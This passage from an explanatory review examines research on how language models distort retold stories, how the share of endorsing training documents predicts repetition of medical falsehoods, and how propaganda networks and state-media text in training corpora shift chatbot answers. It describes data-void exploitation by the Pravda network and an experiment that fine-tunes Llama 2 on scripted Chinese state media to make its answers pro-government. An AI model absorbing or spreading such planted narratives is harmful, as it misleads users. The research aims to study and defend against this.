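Emotion also moved toward a default. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote five versions of a post about leaving a job and moving to Seattle, each expressing a different emotion, and had a language model identify the main emotion at intervals. After 100 steps, 96% of the anxious posts were still anxious and 94% of the angry ones were still angry, but only 4% of the disgusted ones were still disgusted, and 61% had become hopeful. This shift from disgust to hope is hard to reconcile with a general bias toward negative content. However,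 Acerbi and Stubbersfield counted which events were retained, not the tone of the whole text, and the model they tested was three years older.

### Lost details and altered facts

Ghafouri and Ferrara also measured leveling directly. They invented a 195-word news article about the city of Riverside spending $4.7 million to renovate its libraries, and marked 26 details in it, including names, dates, figures, quotations and hedges. After 100 steps, an average of 8.8 details remained, or 34%. Most of the loss occurred within the first 20 steps. People in Allport and Postman's experiments lost about 70% of the details within five or six tellings, but they were speaking from memory, while the model had the text in its input.

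The final versions were about 50 words long and had roughly one marked detail for every six words, compared with one for every seven or eight in the original. The model shortened the article by dropping whole statements and didn't pad the rest with generalities.

Every chain kept the name of the city, and most kept the cost, but half of the quotations, hedges and supporting claims were gone within one to three steps. The article contained only two hedges, so the figure for hedges is weak evidence by itself, but cautious language also disappeared in the sweetener experiment.

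Human storytellers often drop or change the places in a story. Bartlett's readers gradually lost the place names in "The War of the Ghosts", and people who tell legends like "The Kentucky Fried Rat" move them from town to town. If models generally keep the place, a chain of models will produce shorter copies of the same claim rather than new local variants. One article about a city is not enough to show that they do, particularly because the city was the article's subject.

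Ghafouri and Ferrara then recruited about 200 people for each experiment to read either the original or a version from the end of the chain. Readers of the original library article answered 81% of the factual questions correctly, compared with 42% for readers of the final version. Most readers of the final version could still give the cost and the percentage of residents in favor, but only 1% could identify the councilman who voted against the plan. Yet in the sweetener experiment, people rated the final versions as more credible than the originals. For the most cautious passage, the credibility rating rose from 3.78 to 4.42 on a seven-point scale, and willingness to share it rose from 3.19 to 4.20.

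Chains can also change facts without shortening the text. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025) had small open models translate English passages into another language and back, 100 times. It used 150 passages each from book summaries, film scripts and BBC news. A separate model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, split each English version into statements and checked them against the original.

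Llama 3.1 repeatedly translated one BBC report into Thai and back. The original described a lorry driver who was fined after slabs fell off his vehicle on a bend and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. By the tenth round, a bus was fined $50,000 after a large rock fell off it. By the fiftieth, the bus received $50,000 in compensation because a rock had struck it, and the story included an explosion. In the last version, a small car received the compensation.

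The figure of 50,000 survived all 100 rounds, but it changed from the value of a car to a fine and then to a payment. The vehicle at fault became the victim. A count of surviving details would include the number, even though the original claim about it was lost. An indexer might not recognize the last version as the same story, since it shares little with the first except an accident and the figure.

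Translating through Thai distorted the texts much more than translating through French. On the news reports, factual accuracy fell more than four times as fast through Thai as through French for Llama, and more than five times as fast for Mistral, the other main model. When every round went through French, Thai, Chinese and German, only about 5% of the statements matched the original after ten rounds, or fifty translations. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that languages differed because the models had seen less text in some of them during training. This is plausible, but Thai also differs from English more than French does in script and grammar, and the experiment can't separate these causes.

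### How much the instructions matter

According to Allport and Postman, rumors shrink as people pass them on. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Prosocial Irrationality for LLM Agents*, found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both tended to expand the stories they retold. The researchers passed ten short stories along chains of 15 agents, each a separate copy of the model, with ten runs per story. The prompts told the agents to paraphrase, to stop them from copying the message.

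Different instructions may explain why models shortened the text in the other experiments. Acerbi and Stubbersfield asked for a shorter story, and Ghafouri and Ferrara asked the model to "share the important parts" with the next agent. Both instructions require the model to leave things out, while a request to paraphrase does not and may encourage it to add explanations and connecting phrases.

The prompt can't be the whole explanation, however. In the chains that Perez and colleagues ran, GPT-3.5 and the smaller Llama model tended to shorten texts while GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral lengthened them, though all had the same tasks. GPT-3.5 therefore shortened texts in this study but lengthened them in Liu and colleagues' study. An attractor could account for this, because a model that drifts toward a typical length will expand short texts and cut long ones. Liu and colleagues started with short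 messages, whereas Perez and colleagues chose texts with a wide range of lengths. Testing this would require giving the same model short and long versions of one story with the same prompt.

Instructions also affect accuracy. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) audits 576 social simulations that use language models and repeats five of them with changed prompts. One of the five is Liu and colleagues' rumor chain, in which the original prompt told agents to pass on the message "as accurately as possible". The repeat experiment used GPT-3.5 with 20 texts, 15 steps and five runs per text. Without that instruction, the messages lost similarity to the original significantly faster.

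In a third condition, the prompt told the agents to be as inaccurate as possible. The results did not differ significantly from those with no instruction about accuracy (P = 0.079), but this doesn't show that the two conditions were equivalent. The estimated coefficient was 0.044, larger than the 0.011 for removing the demand for accuracy, but much less certain. The safer conclusion is that part of the fidelity in the original study came from the prompt's demand for accuracy.

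Mohamed and colleagues found the same tendency in translation, where stricter prompts preserved more facts. Lowering the temperature, which makes the choice of each word less random, also helped. At a temperature close to zero, translations through French lost a few facts in the first two rounds and then remained stable, while at a temperature of 1 they kept getting worse. Anyone reporting how much a model distorts a story therefore needs to include both the prompt and the temperature.

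Even a small change in the stated audience can change the tone of a retelling. At the end of each 100-step chain, Ghafouri and Ferrara asked Gemini to share the message with a human reader instead of another AI agent. The library article hardly changed. But among posts that began anxious, the share still anxious fell from 96% after the 100 steps to 27% after this one step, mostly because they became hopeful.

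Another problem is that models have read about experiments like these. For *The PIMMUR Principles*, the researchers showed six recent models the prompts from the simulations and asked what each was for. In studies of how information and misinformation spread, the models recognized the purpose about 73% of the time. A model that recognizes a telephone game might distort a message because it has read that messages get distorted in the game. The recognition test doesn't show that this happened, but the possibility is a reason to use prompts that look like ordinary work, such as a request to update a colleague.

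### What similarity scores miss

Liu and colleagues measured distortion by semantic similarity, as did the researchers who repeated their experiment. A program turns the original and the retelling into embeddings and calculates how closely they match. This score can't distinguish between the three processes. A retelling of the invented message about the bag at Hill Street station might drop the ticket machine and the blue color, or it might keep both and change the umbrella to a gun. Both changes could lower the score equally, although only the second starts a rumor about a weapon.

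A similarity score can miss a lot of leveling. The final versions of the library article had lost two-thirds of their details but still had a similarity of about 0.78 to the original. Liu and colleagues counted a message as distorted only if its similarity was below 0.74. The two studies may not have used the same program, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but a text could easily lose most of its details and still not count as distorted under a threshold like this.

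Liu and colleagues also had people and language models judge whether the messages still conveyed the same information. For GPT-3.5, 76% of messages were distorted according to the similarity score, 46% according to the human judges and 37% according to the language models. For GPT-4, the figures were 0% according to the similarity score and 9.5% according to the human judges. Compared with the human judgments, the similarity score overestimated distortion for GPT-3.5 and underestimated it for GPT-4, so a different threshold would not have fixed both errors.

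The check that Mohamed and colleagues used has a different limitation. It tests whether each statement in the new version agrees with the original, so it detects altered and added facts but largely misses leveling. A text that drops half of the original's facts and keeps the rest intact can still score well.

| Study | Leveling | Sharpening | Assimilation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acerbi and Stubbersfield | Yes, but the prompt required it | Partly, by the kind of detail that survived | Only for ambiguous details |
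| Perez and colleagues | Only as a change in length | No | Only as a drift in tone and difficulty |
| Liu and colleagues | Only as a change in length | No | No |
| Mohamed and colleagues | No | No | Altered facts, but not whether they fit an expectation |
| Ghafouri and Ferrara | Yes, with 26 marked details | Partly, by the kind of detail that survived | Only as a drift in certainty and emotion |
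| *The PIMMUR Principles* | No | No | No |

None of these studies fully measured sharpening, because none tested whether a surviving detail's share of the text grew more than shortening alone would explain. The library article shrank from 195 words to about 50, so a detail's share would have to grow by a factor of more than 3.9 to count as sharpening.

Assimilation matters most for false claims, but these studies measured it least. To measure it, a researcher must predict the direction of change before running the chain. For example, a researcher who predicts that the guard in the station will become a police officer can count how often that happens, and how often the officer becomes a guard in a second story that starts with an officer instead. A strong imbalance would be evidence that an expectation shaped the retelling. Without the second story, the change could be random error.

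### From retelling to recall

In all these experiments, the story was in the model's input. But somebody who asks a chatbot why people think spinach is rich in iron doesn't supply the tale of the misplaced decimal point. If the model tells that tale without searching the web, it must have learned it in training. A chain shows how a model changes a text it is given, but not which falsehoods it will repeat from training.

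Drawing conclusions about recall from retelling means assuming that the same learned tendencies govern both. If they do, the version a model pushes a story toward in a chain of retellings would also be the version it gives when someone asks about the subject.

Even rare changes can add up when a story is retold many times. One example is the legend about George Dantzig, who solved two unsolved problems he had mistaken for homework. Suppose a model changes the homework to a final exam 2% of the time when it retells the homework version, and changes the exam back to homework 1% of the time when it retells the exam version. If many chains of retellings start with the homework version, about 6% will have the exam after three retellings and 63% after 100. In the long run the share approaches 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.01), or two-thirds.

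None of these numbers determines how the model will answer when a user asks what happened to Dantzig, because faithful retelling is not evidence of accurate recall. A model that copies the homework version correctly 98% of the time when given the text could still mention an exam every time it answers from memory. It could also mention homework every time, if it learned the true account well and its errors in retelling are just slips.

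A link has some theoretical support, since a long chain of idealized listeners can converge on their prior expectations. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) applies this idea to language models. Over ten generations, five separate runs became more alike, with more regular grammar and less variety in sentence structure. The paper interprets the shared end state as the model's "prior", its built-in expectation about language. But the results concern grammar and word frequencies, so they are weak evidence about whether a model treats a legend as true.

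Perez and colleagues chose not to assume that models have priors in the way people do. When they compared base models with post-trained versions, they found that post-training had moved the attractors for length and difficulty and strengthened the attraction toward low toxicity. The text at the end of a chain therefore reflects post-training and the prompt as well as the pretraining corpus.

Acerbi and Stubbersfield argue that a content bias in a model can only come from its training material, which contains many threats and much gossip because people like to pass them on. This is a reasonable explanation, but they didn't examine the training data or train a second model on different text. Even if they are right, a model could learn from its corpus that summaries usually mention dangers without learning any particular false story about one.

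Open-ended conversations give some evidence that models can add content that was not in the input. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* mentions Anthropic's 2025 report that two copies of Claude Opus 4 talking to each other repeatedly drifted into what the company called a "spiritual bliss" state. It also mentions later work on DeepSeek-V3, in which how a conversation began predicted the state it reached. So the starting text can matter even when a model has strong tendencies of its own.

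The most relevant result in *The PIMMUR Principles* comes from its fake news simulation, not its rumor chain. The original prompt told GPT-3.5 agents to show confirmation bias, a preference for information that fits existing beliefs. Without that instruction, the average share of agents who believed the news by the end fell from 56% to 33%. The agents often rejected false scientific claims, such as one about hurricanes at the equator, using geography learned in training. Stored knowledge can therefore influence how a model treats a story in its input. But these agents were deciding whether to believe a claim, and a model that only has to pass one on may not use that knowledge.

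Testing the link between retelling and recall requires well-known stories, so most of the chain studies are less useful here because of the texts they chose. Ghafouri and Ferrara invented their article, and Mohamed and colleagues chose news from 2024 to reduce the chance that the models had already seen it. Both choices were sensible for measuring distortion, but a model can't drift toward the popular version of a story if no popular version exists.

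Such a test could use the Dantzig legend and several dozen others with documented variants. For each legend, a researcher would start chains from an accurate but less familiar version and record which new details appear. In separate sessions, the researcher would ask each model about the subject without supplying a text. If the models that added Einstein and the final exam to their chains tended to be the same ones that mentioned them from memory, retelling would be a useful guide to recall. The researcher would also need a matching story about an invented mathematician, since a model might add a famous scientist to any story of this kind.

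None of the chain studies made this comparison. Until someone does, a tester should treat a chain as evidence about how a model handles a text, and question the model directly to find out which falsehoods it has learned.

The assumption isn't needed when a chatbot searches the web, because the false story, or an article debunking it, is then in the input. The experiments on retelling apply fairly directly to this case, in which the chatbot usually retells the story only once. A tester could give a model a fact-check of the Springfield rumor, ask for a two-sentence summary, and check whether it includes the statement that officials had no credible reports. A summary that keeps the town, the immigrants and the pets but omits that statement turns the correction back into the rumor.

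## How often a falsehood appears in training data and how often models repeat it

A few developers of open models publish the text their models learned from. Researchers can search this text for a false claim, count the matches, and ask the model about the same subject. However, different ways of counting can give opposite results. For example, many web pages that mention vaccines and autism exist to deny a connection, but a simple search counts them along with the pages that assert one.

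### Four ways to count a falsehood

Suppose 1,000 documents in a corpus mention the belief that cracking your knuckles leads to arthritis. Of these, 500 take no side, 300 say the belief is false and 200 say it is true, but 150 of those 200 are copies of a single article.

| Quantity | What it counts | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mentions | All documents that contain the claim | 1,000 |
| Endorsing documents | Documents that present the claim as true | 200 |
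| Support ratio | Endorsing documents as a share of those that take a side | 40% |
| Distinct endorsing documents | Endorsing documents, with each set of copies counted once | 51 |

Removing the copies also lowers the support ratio. If none of the 300 documents that reject the belief are copies, the ratio falls to 51 / (51 + 300), or about 15%.

Mentions are the easiest to count, because a program only has to search for keywords. Counting endorsements requires a person to read the documents or a language model to sort them. Copies also complicate the count. Developers try to remove them, but *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) notes that near-duplicates and paraphrased templates remain even in heavily filtered corpora such as Dolma, an open collection of about 2.3 trillion words and parts of words.

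A model probably learns less from another copy of a text than from a new wording. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which models could use a fact in new contexts only after seeing it presented in varied ways, although five versions were enough. For false claims, the effect of repetition may depend on plausibility. *Believe It or Not* (2025) found that training repeatedly on a small set of documents worked well for plausible falsehoods but less well for outlandish ones. A legend that people retell in their own words adds many distinct documents to a corpus, while a press release that a hundred websites copy adds only one. Uther decided not to print counts of folktale variants partly because of a similar concern.

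### How document counts predict factual recall

The early work on document counts dealt with true facts. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the documents relevant to each of thousands of trivia questions. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted every document that mentions both Dante and Florence. A program first had to identify the people, places and things named in 2.1 terabytes of text, which took about three weeks.

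BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when its training corpus had around ten relevant documents, and more than 55% when it had around 10,000. On average, each tenfold increase in documents added roughly ten percentage points. People who could read the background text did best on the questions with the fewest documents, so the model's lower accuracy on rare facts was not simply because those questions were harder.

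To test whether the documents caused the difference, Kandpal and colleagues trained a smaller model twice on C4, a corpus of web pages. Before the second run, they deleted every document relevant to a sample of the questions, about 30% of the corpus. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) later found that frequency also strongly predicted recall across languages in OLMo, another open model, and that the relationship appeared early in training.

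The counts were rough. When Kandpal and colleagues checked 300 of the documents by hand, 33% contained enough information to answer the question, another 27% contained something relevant, and 40% were no help. This imprecision matters little for trivia, where the counts only have to separate common facts from rare ones. Also, hardly anyone disputes where Dante was born, so a document that mentions his birth and Florence almost always supports the right answer.

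The method doesn't work for disputed claims because it would count an article debunking the link between vaccines and autism as a relevant document, just as it would an article promoting the link.

Kandpal and colleagues also ranked the same questions by document count in five corpora, and the rankings were very similar, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. Testers who work with closed models can therefore get a fair idea of how common a fact was in an unpublished training corpus by counting documents in a published one. Nobody has shown that this also works for the share of documents that endorse a falsehood.

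### Twelve disputed medical claims

Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *Diagnosing our datasets*, distinguished text that endorses a claim from text that only mentions it. They chose 12 keyword pairs, such as vaccines and autism, 5G and COVID, and magnet therapy and arthritis, to represent unsupported or debunked medical claims. They then searched for these pairs in the open corpora Dolma, C4 and RedPajama.

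The researchers also questioned four models. Three were each trained on one of the corpora: OLMo Instruct on Dolma, Flan-T5 on C4 and Alpaca on RedPajama. The fourth was Llama 3.1 Instruct, whose corpus is not public. For every claim, they asked each model a direct question, such as "Is there any evidence that X causes Y?", and a question with a false presupposition, such as "How does X cause Y?". One researcher sorted the answers by hand.

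| Type of question | Denied the claim | Neutral | Supported the claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct | 85% | 4% | 10% |
| With a false presupposition | 54% | 13% | 31% |

If each model answered each question once, there were 48 answers of each type, so 10% is about five answers and 31% about fifteen. All four models correctly answered that there was no reliable evidence for treating cancer with chelation, a procedure that removes metals from the blood. When asked how chelation treats cancer, Flan-T5 answered that doctors use it for that purpose, while Alpaca and Llama 3.1 hinted that it might work before mentioning the lack of evidence. Models with extra medical training were no safer on direct questions, where they supported the claim in 17% of answers. They supported it in 27% of answers to questions with a false presupposition.

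Jia and colleagues could not read every document, so they estimated the number of supporting ones from a sample. They began with T, the number of documents in the corpus that contain both keywords. Many of these have nothing to do with the claim, because a long page can mention fluoride in one place and cancer in another. They therefore looked for documents in which the two words appear within 200 characters of each other, and calculated c, the share of the documents they scanned that met this condition. GPT-4o then labeled up to 100 of the close matches as supporting the claim (s), against it (a) or unknown (u). From these numbers they calculated

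support ratio = s / (s + a)

supporting documents = s / (s + a + u) × c × T

For example, suppose 200,000 documents contain both words, and the words are close together in a quarter of the documents scanned. If GPT-4o labels 24 of 100 close matches as supporting, 36 as against and 40 as unknown, the support ratio is 24/60, or 40%. The estimated number of supporting documents is 0.24 × 0.25 × 200,000, or 12,000.

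Only 60 documents took a side, so that ratio has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points in either direction. It also excludes the many documents labeled unknown. Many of these were low-quality pages, such as long lists of terms, and often duplicated each other. Jia and colleagues suggest that counting only unique documents might predict the models' answers better, but did not try it.

### Vaccines and fluoride

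The claim linking vaccines to autism had by far the most supporting documents in Dolma, about 46,000, with a support ratio of 31%. The claim that fluoride in drinking water increases the risk of cancer had only about 5,000 supporting documents, but its support ratio was 61%. None of the three models with open corpora denied the fluoride claim.

Jia and colleagues don't list the number of refuting documents, but it follows from the other two figures. The same sample and the same multiplication produce both estimates, so

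refuting documents = supporting documents × (1 − support ratio) / support ratio

The vaccine-autism claim had 46,000 supporting documents and an estimated 102,000 refuting ones (46,000 × 0.69/0.31). The fluoride claim had 5,000 supporting documents and an estimated 3,200 refuting ones (5,000 × 0.39/0.61). The vaccine claim therefore had about nine times as many supporting documents as the fluoride claim and about 32 times as many refuting ones.

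| Claim, in Dolma | Supporting documents | Support ratio | Implied refuting documents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vaccines cause autism | 46,000 | 31% | 102,000 |
| Ivermectin treats COVID | 27,000 | 30% | 63,000 |
| Gerson therapy treats cancer | 7,200 | 52% | 6,600 |
| Fluoride causes cancer | 5,000 | 61% | 3,200 |
| Magnet therapy treats arthritis | 330 | 66% | 170 |
| Vaccines contain microchips | 330 | 4% | 7,900 |

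The last two rows are even easier to compare because both claims have about 330 supporting documents. When asked directly whether there is evidence that vaccines contain microchips, every model denied it, but none of the three models with open corpora denied that magnets help arthritis. The obvious difference is that thousands of people had written that vaccines don't contain microchips, while very few had written that magnets don't cure arthritis.

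Sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap between vaccines and fluoride. Even if only 50 documents on each subject took a side, the margin of error would run from about 18% to 44% for the vaccine ratio and from about 47% to 75% for the fluoride ratio. These ranges assume GPT-4o labeled the documents correctly.

The ratio should matter because models learn by predicting text. If most documents that discuss fluoride and cancer assert a link, a sentence asserting the link is the likelier continuation, whether there are 500 such documents or 50,000. The number of documents should have more effect on whether the model learns anything about the subject at all.

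This could also explain part of the effect of false presuppositions. Most people who write "how vaccines cause autism" believe that vaccines do. The support ratio is probably well above 31% among documents with that wording, and a question that uses it steers the model toward those documents. Jia and colleagues did not measure the ratio separately for different wordings, so this explanation is a guess.

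A model's preference for right over wrong answers can differ from their ratio in its training data. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026), a small model was trained on each problem once with the right answer and once with a random wrong one. It preferred the right answer 59% of the time. Models smaller than this did no better than chance.

### How strong the link is

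The overall statistics are less striking than the contrast between individual claims. Jia and colleagues gave each answer 0 points for a denial, 1 for a neutral answer and 2 for support, and added the points for the two questions about each claim. The rank correlation between these scores and the two measures of frequency was 0.28 for the support ratio and −0.20 for the number of supporting documents. A rank correlation is 1 if two rankings agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

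The ratio did better, but neither correlation is clearly different from zero. With only 12 claims, a correlation would have to be about 0.59 to pass the usual test of statistical significance.

Jia and colleagues also compared the six claims that had the highest ratios with the six that had the lowest. Alpaca's average score was 1.5 for the first group and 0.5 for the second. The result reversed when they divided the claims by number of supporting documents instead. Claims with more supporting documents averaged 0.67, and those with fewer averaged 1.33.

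OLMo averaged 0.67 on the claims with high ratios and 0.33 on those with low ratios. Over six claims, that is four points against two, a difference that changing one answer from denial to support could produce. OLMo denied neither the fluoride claim nor the magnet claim. If this was true of both types of question, those two claims account for all four points in the high group, and OLMo must have denied every other claim in that group, including the one about Gerson therapy, an alternative diet endorsed by most of the Dolma documents that took a side.

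In the same study, Jia and colleagues found a much stronger relationship for medical abbreviations. Across 147 pairs of an abbreviation and its meaning, models' accuracy had a correlation of between 0.56 and 0.72 with the estimated number of documents that used the abbreviation in that sense. The result is clearer partly because the sample is larger. Another reason may be that people rarely disagree online about what an abbreviation means, so additional documents only give a model more chances to learn it, whereas additional documents about a disputed claim can make a model more or less likely to repeat the claim.

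The results also call for caution because the three models with open corpora are several years old and have between 7 and 11 billion parameters, and a single person labeled their answers. The ratio for a claim could also vary between corpora. For the claim that a bleach solution treats autism, it was 6% in Dolma and 58% in C4, although the C4 figure represents only about eight supporting documents.

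The claims also differ in ways unrelated to the corpus. A harmful chemical in the water supply is more believable than a microchip in a syringe. The controversy over vaccines and autism is also famous, so developers are more likely to have included it in post-training examples. Either difference could produce the same pattern of answers even if the support ratio had no effect. A stronger test would repeat Kandpal and colleagues' deletion experiment, but remove refutations of the vaccine claim until its support ratio matched the fluoride claim's. If the model then stopped denying the vaccine claim, the ratio would be the likely cause.

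### Asking models how common a statement is

Most developers of leading models don't publish their training data, so it would be useful if a model could estimate how often a statement appears in its own. In *On Fact and Frequency*, van de Sande, Acar and colleagues (2025) asked models for such estimates, though for a different purpose. They took statements about climate change that a model had correctly identified as false and rewrote each in six uncertain forms, for example by adding "may" or "it is believed that". They tested a version of GPT-4o, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V2.

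After the rewriting, the models stopped calling the statements false in about 25% of cases. Phrases such as "it is believed" had the largest effect, changing the answer about half the time. The new answer was sometimes correct, because a sentence like "Some people believe the earth is flat" is a true statement about people.

The researchers then asked each model to rate from 1 to 100 how often people make statements of that type. Models were more likely to drop the label "false" for statements they rated as more frequent. An extra ten points roughly doubled the odds of dropping the label for the version of GPT-4o tested and raised them by about 28% for Llama 3. The ratings explained little of the variation for Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V2.

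This result doesn't show that models accept whatever appeared most often in their training data, because van de Sande and colleagues took the frequencies from the models' own answers and did not count anything in a corpus. A model could give a high number because a statement sounds reasonable, and reject the label "false" for the same reason. The question's wording is also ambiguous, since statements "of this type" could mean the particular claim about the climate or any sentence beginning "it is believed". The numbers therefore can't yet replace any of the four counts. To test whether they could, a researcher would have to collect them from a model with an open corpus and compare them with counts from that corpus.

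### What a fact-check adds

If models are less likely to repeat a falsehood when a larger share of the text about it refutes it, publishing a refutation should help, especially for an obscure claim. *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation* tested four leading models on 63 fabrications from eight known influence operations. Of the 2,268 responses, 81% rejected the fabrication, 3% repeated it, and 16% left it unclear whether the fabrication was true.

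The models rejected a fabrication 93% of the time when at least one fact-checking organization certified by the International Fact-Checking Network had debunked it, and 76% of the time when no certified organization had checked it.

This comparison is less precise than the number of responses suggests. Each fabrication received an average of 36 responses, and responses about the same fabrication are likely to be similar. If every fabrication had the same number of responses, the percentages imply that fact-checkers had covered only about 18 of the 63, so the comparison is between about 18 fabrications and about 45 others.

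Those two groups probably differ in other ways. Fact-checkers usually choose stories that have spread widely, and journalists are also more likely to report on these, so a model may have learned from the news coverage instead of the fact-check. Older stories have had more time to attract a fact-check and to enter the training data along with other criticism. Some fabrications may also be easier for both fact-checkers and models to disprove. But popular fabrications have more pages endorsing them, which should make the models do worse. The true effect of a fact-check could therefore be smaller or larger than 17 percentage points.

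In an exploratory part of the audit, models repeated the specific vocabulary of published corrections when those corrections were available during training. This is better evidence that the fact-checks themselves mattered, because general skepticism would not produce the same words. A model could still have picked up the wording from a newspaper that quoted the fact-check. Testing the same fabrication on models trained shortly before and shortly after its fact-check appeared would separate these explanations more clearly.

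The audit also suggests that factors other than the support ratio affect whether models repeat a falsehood. Suppose ten websites publish a fabrication and one fact-checker debunks it. The ratio falls only from 100% to 91%, so a model that followed the ratio would still repeat the story. If one fact-check is enough to prevent that, something in training must give it more influence than the ten false articles. The models also rejected about three-quarters of the fabrications that no certified organization had checked, perhaps because the stories conflicted with other things they had learned or because post-training had made them cautious about political accusations.

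A fact-check doesn't always work, either, as Full Fact found with its own articles.

### Flooding the web and data voids

A data void is a subject on which almost nobody has written anything reliable. Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd described the problem in 2019 in search engines, which have to return something even when the only pages on a subject are bad. In a data void, a handful of documents can bring the support ratio for a false claim close to 100%.

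*AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) argues that Russia deliberately exploits such gaps. Its main example is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish tens of thousands of pro-Kremlin articles a week. In January 2025, Russian state media reported that a Danish F-16 pilot and instructor called Jepp Hansen had died in an attack on the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih. The Danish military said it had no such instructor. Before this, the name had been associated online only with an obscure nineteenth-century immigrant to America, so there was little to contradict the story, and several chatbots repeated it. By contrast, news organizations around the world had covered the Bucha massacre, and every chatbot tested except DeepSeek correctly called it a Russian atrocity.

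Sadeghi works for NewsGuard, which sells AI companies a product for blocking such claims and so has a commercial interest in the problem. NewsGuard reported in March 2025 that leading chatbots had repeated the Pravda network's claims a third of the time. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) criticizes that report for not publishing all its prompts and for using obscure questions designed to evade safety filters.

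They ran their own test on 22 April 2025, with 13 questions and four chatbots that search the web. They put each question to each chatbot four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which produced 416 answers. Three questions were about well-known claims, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine. Five came from NewsGuard, and five copied details that appeared only in Pravda stories, such as a claim that the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia.

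Only 21 answers (5%) supported the false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Of those 34, 14 were answers to NewsGuard's questions, 20 were answers to the questions based on Pravda stories, and none were answers to questions about the well-known claims. Alyukov and colleagues argue that if the flooding had worked, chatbots would have cited Pravda on all kinds of subjects. They conclude that the chatbots used these sites because there was little else for them to find.

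The detailed results weaken the link between supporting false claims and citing Pravda. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim but never cited Pravda. Copilot produced 28 of the 34 Pravda citations, usually in answers that described the claim as unverified or disputed. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a falsehood, so the network was not the cited source for most of the 21. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test other explanations, such as the model inventing the claim.

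In arguing against flooding, Alyukov and colleagues also assume that it would affect every subject if it worked. But a propaganda network has little chance of outweighing thousands of news reports about whether NATO is fighting in Ukraine. If flooding works anywhere, it should work on obscure subjects, which is where the citations appeared. Alyukov and colleagues reply that a network trying to exploit voids would concentrate on niche stories, whereas Pravda translates whatever pro-Kremlin sources publish. This is a reasonable point about the network's intent, but a network that publishes tens of thousands of articles a week will fill some voids without aiming at them.

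Flooding and data voids are therefore better treated as conditions that work together. A void makes a false claim easy to establish, but somebody still has to publish the claim. This distinction affects the choice of remedy. Blocking the Pravda sites removes one supply of false claims, but when NewsGuard repeated its audit in May 2025, some chatbots that no longer cited Pravda repeated the same stories from other propaganda sites. Publishing reliable information on the subject would help against all of these sources, if the chatbot finds it.

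### Propaganda in training data

Alyukov and colleagues tested chatbots with web search, so their test provides little evidence of how propaganda affects training data. The same is true of many chatbot audits. For example, *Claude’s Foreign-Influence Problem* (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026) found that when Claude repeated a pro-Kremlin falsehood in answer to a typical user's question, it cited Russian state-affiliated media every time.

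The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) looked for propaganda in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. According to DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), the archive held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. What else the archive contains on the same subject matters more than its total size, which is roughly two billion items per release. If nobody else has written about a claim, a few dozen Pravda articles could be the only material on it in the archive.

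DFRLab also tested whether a model had learned such material. It gave Llama 3.1 405B, a large base model, the opening of a known article and checked whether the model continued with the original text. The model reproduced, almost word for word, an article about American biological laboratories in Ukraine by RT, a Russian state broadcaster. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. However, the model reproduced nothing from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of the site's pages.

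Meta may have filtered out the Doppelgänger pages before training, or the model may have seen each page too few times to memorize it, while seeing the RT article repeatedly in the same words. In either case, the number of pages in an archive did not reliably predict what the model could reproduce. Completing an article from its first sentence is also different from asserting its claims in answer to a question. The model's training data ended in December 2023, before the Pravda network produced most of its articles, so the test could not measure that network's effect.

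The most thorough evidence on propaganda in training data comes from Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, published in *Nature*. They collected about 530,000 Chinese newspaper articles based on government scripts and about 199,000 articles from an app that teaches the ideas of Xi Jinping. They then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training corpus, for long passages that matched the articles' wording.

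About 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64% of the Chinese documents and about 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. The share was higher among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, reaching 24% for one search term. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would leave most of the copied text in the corpus.

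Waight and colleagues then tested whether such text changes a model's answers. They gave Llama 2, which had been trained on little Chinese text, additional training on one of three sets of Chinese documents: scripted news, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or a random sample from the rest of CulturaX. Training on 6,400 scripted articles made the model's answers in Chinese more favorable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other two sets had a similar but smaller effect. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, but the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country.

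The comparison with other state-controlled news rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that any Chinese news about politics would have had the same effect. But these articles were added in a concentrated block after the model's original training. The same number of articles scattered through a corpus of trillions of words might have a much smaller effect.

Commercial models showed a similar pattern. When GPT-3.5 answered questions about Chinese politics in both Chinese and English, human judges who did not know which was which found the Chinese answer more favorable 75% of the time. On questions unrelated to China, they chose each about equally often. In a wider test of 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders, models tended to be more favorable to governments in the local language than in English if the country had little press freedom. According to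 the study, the commercial model results also held for the newest versions available at publication.

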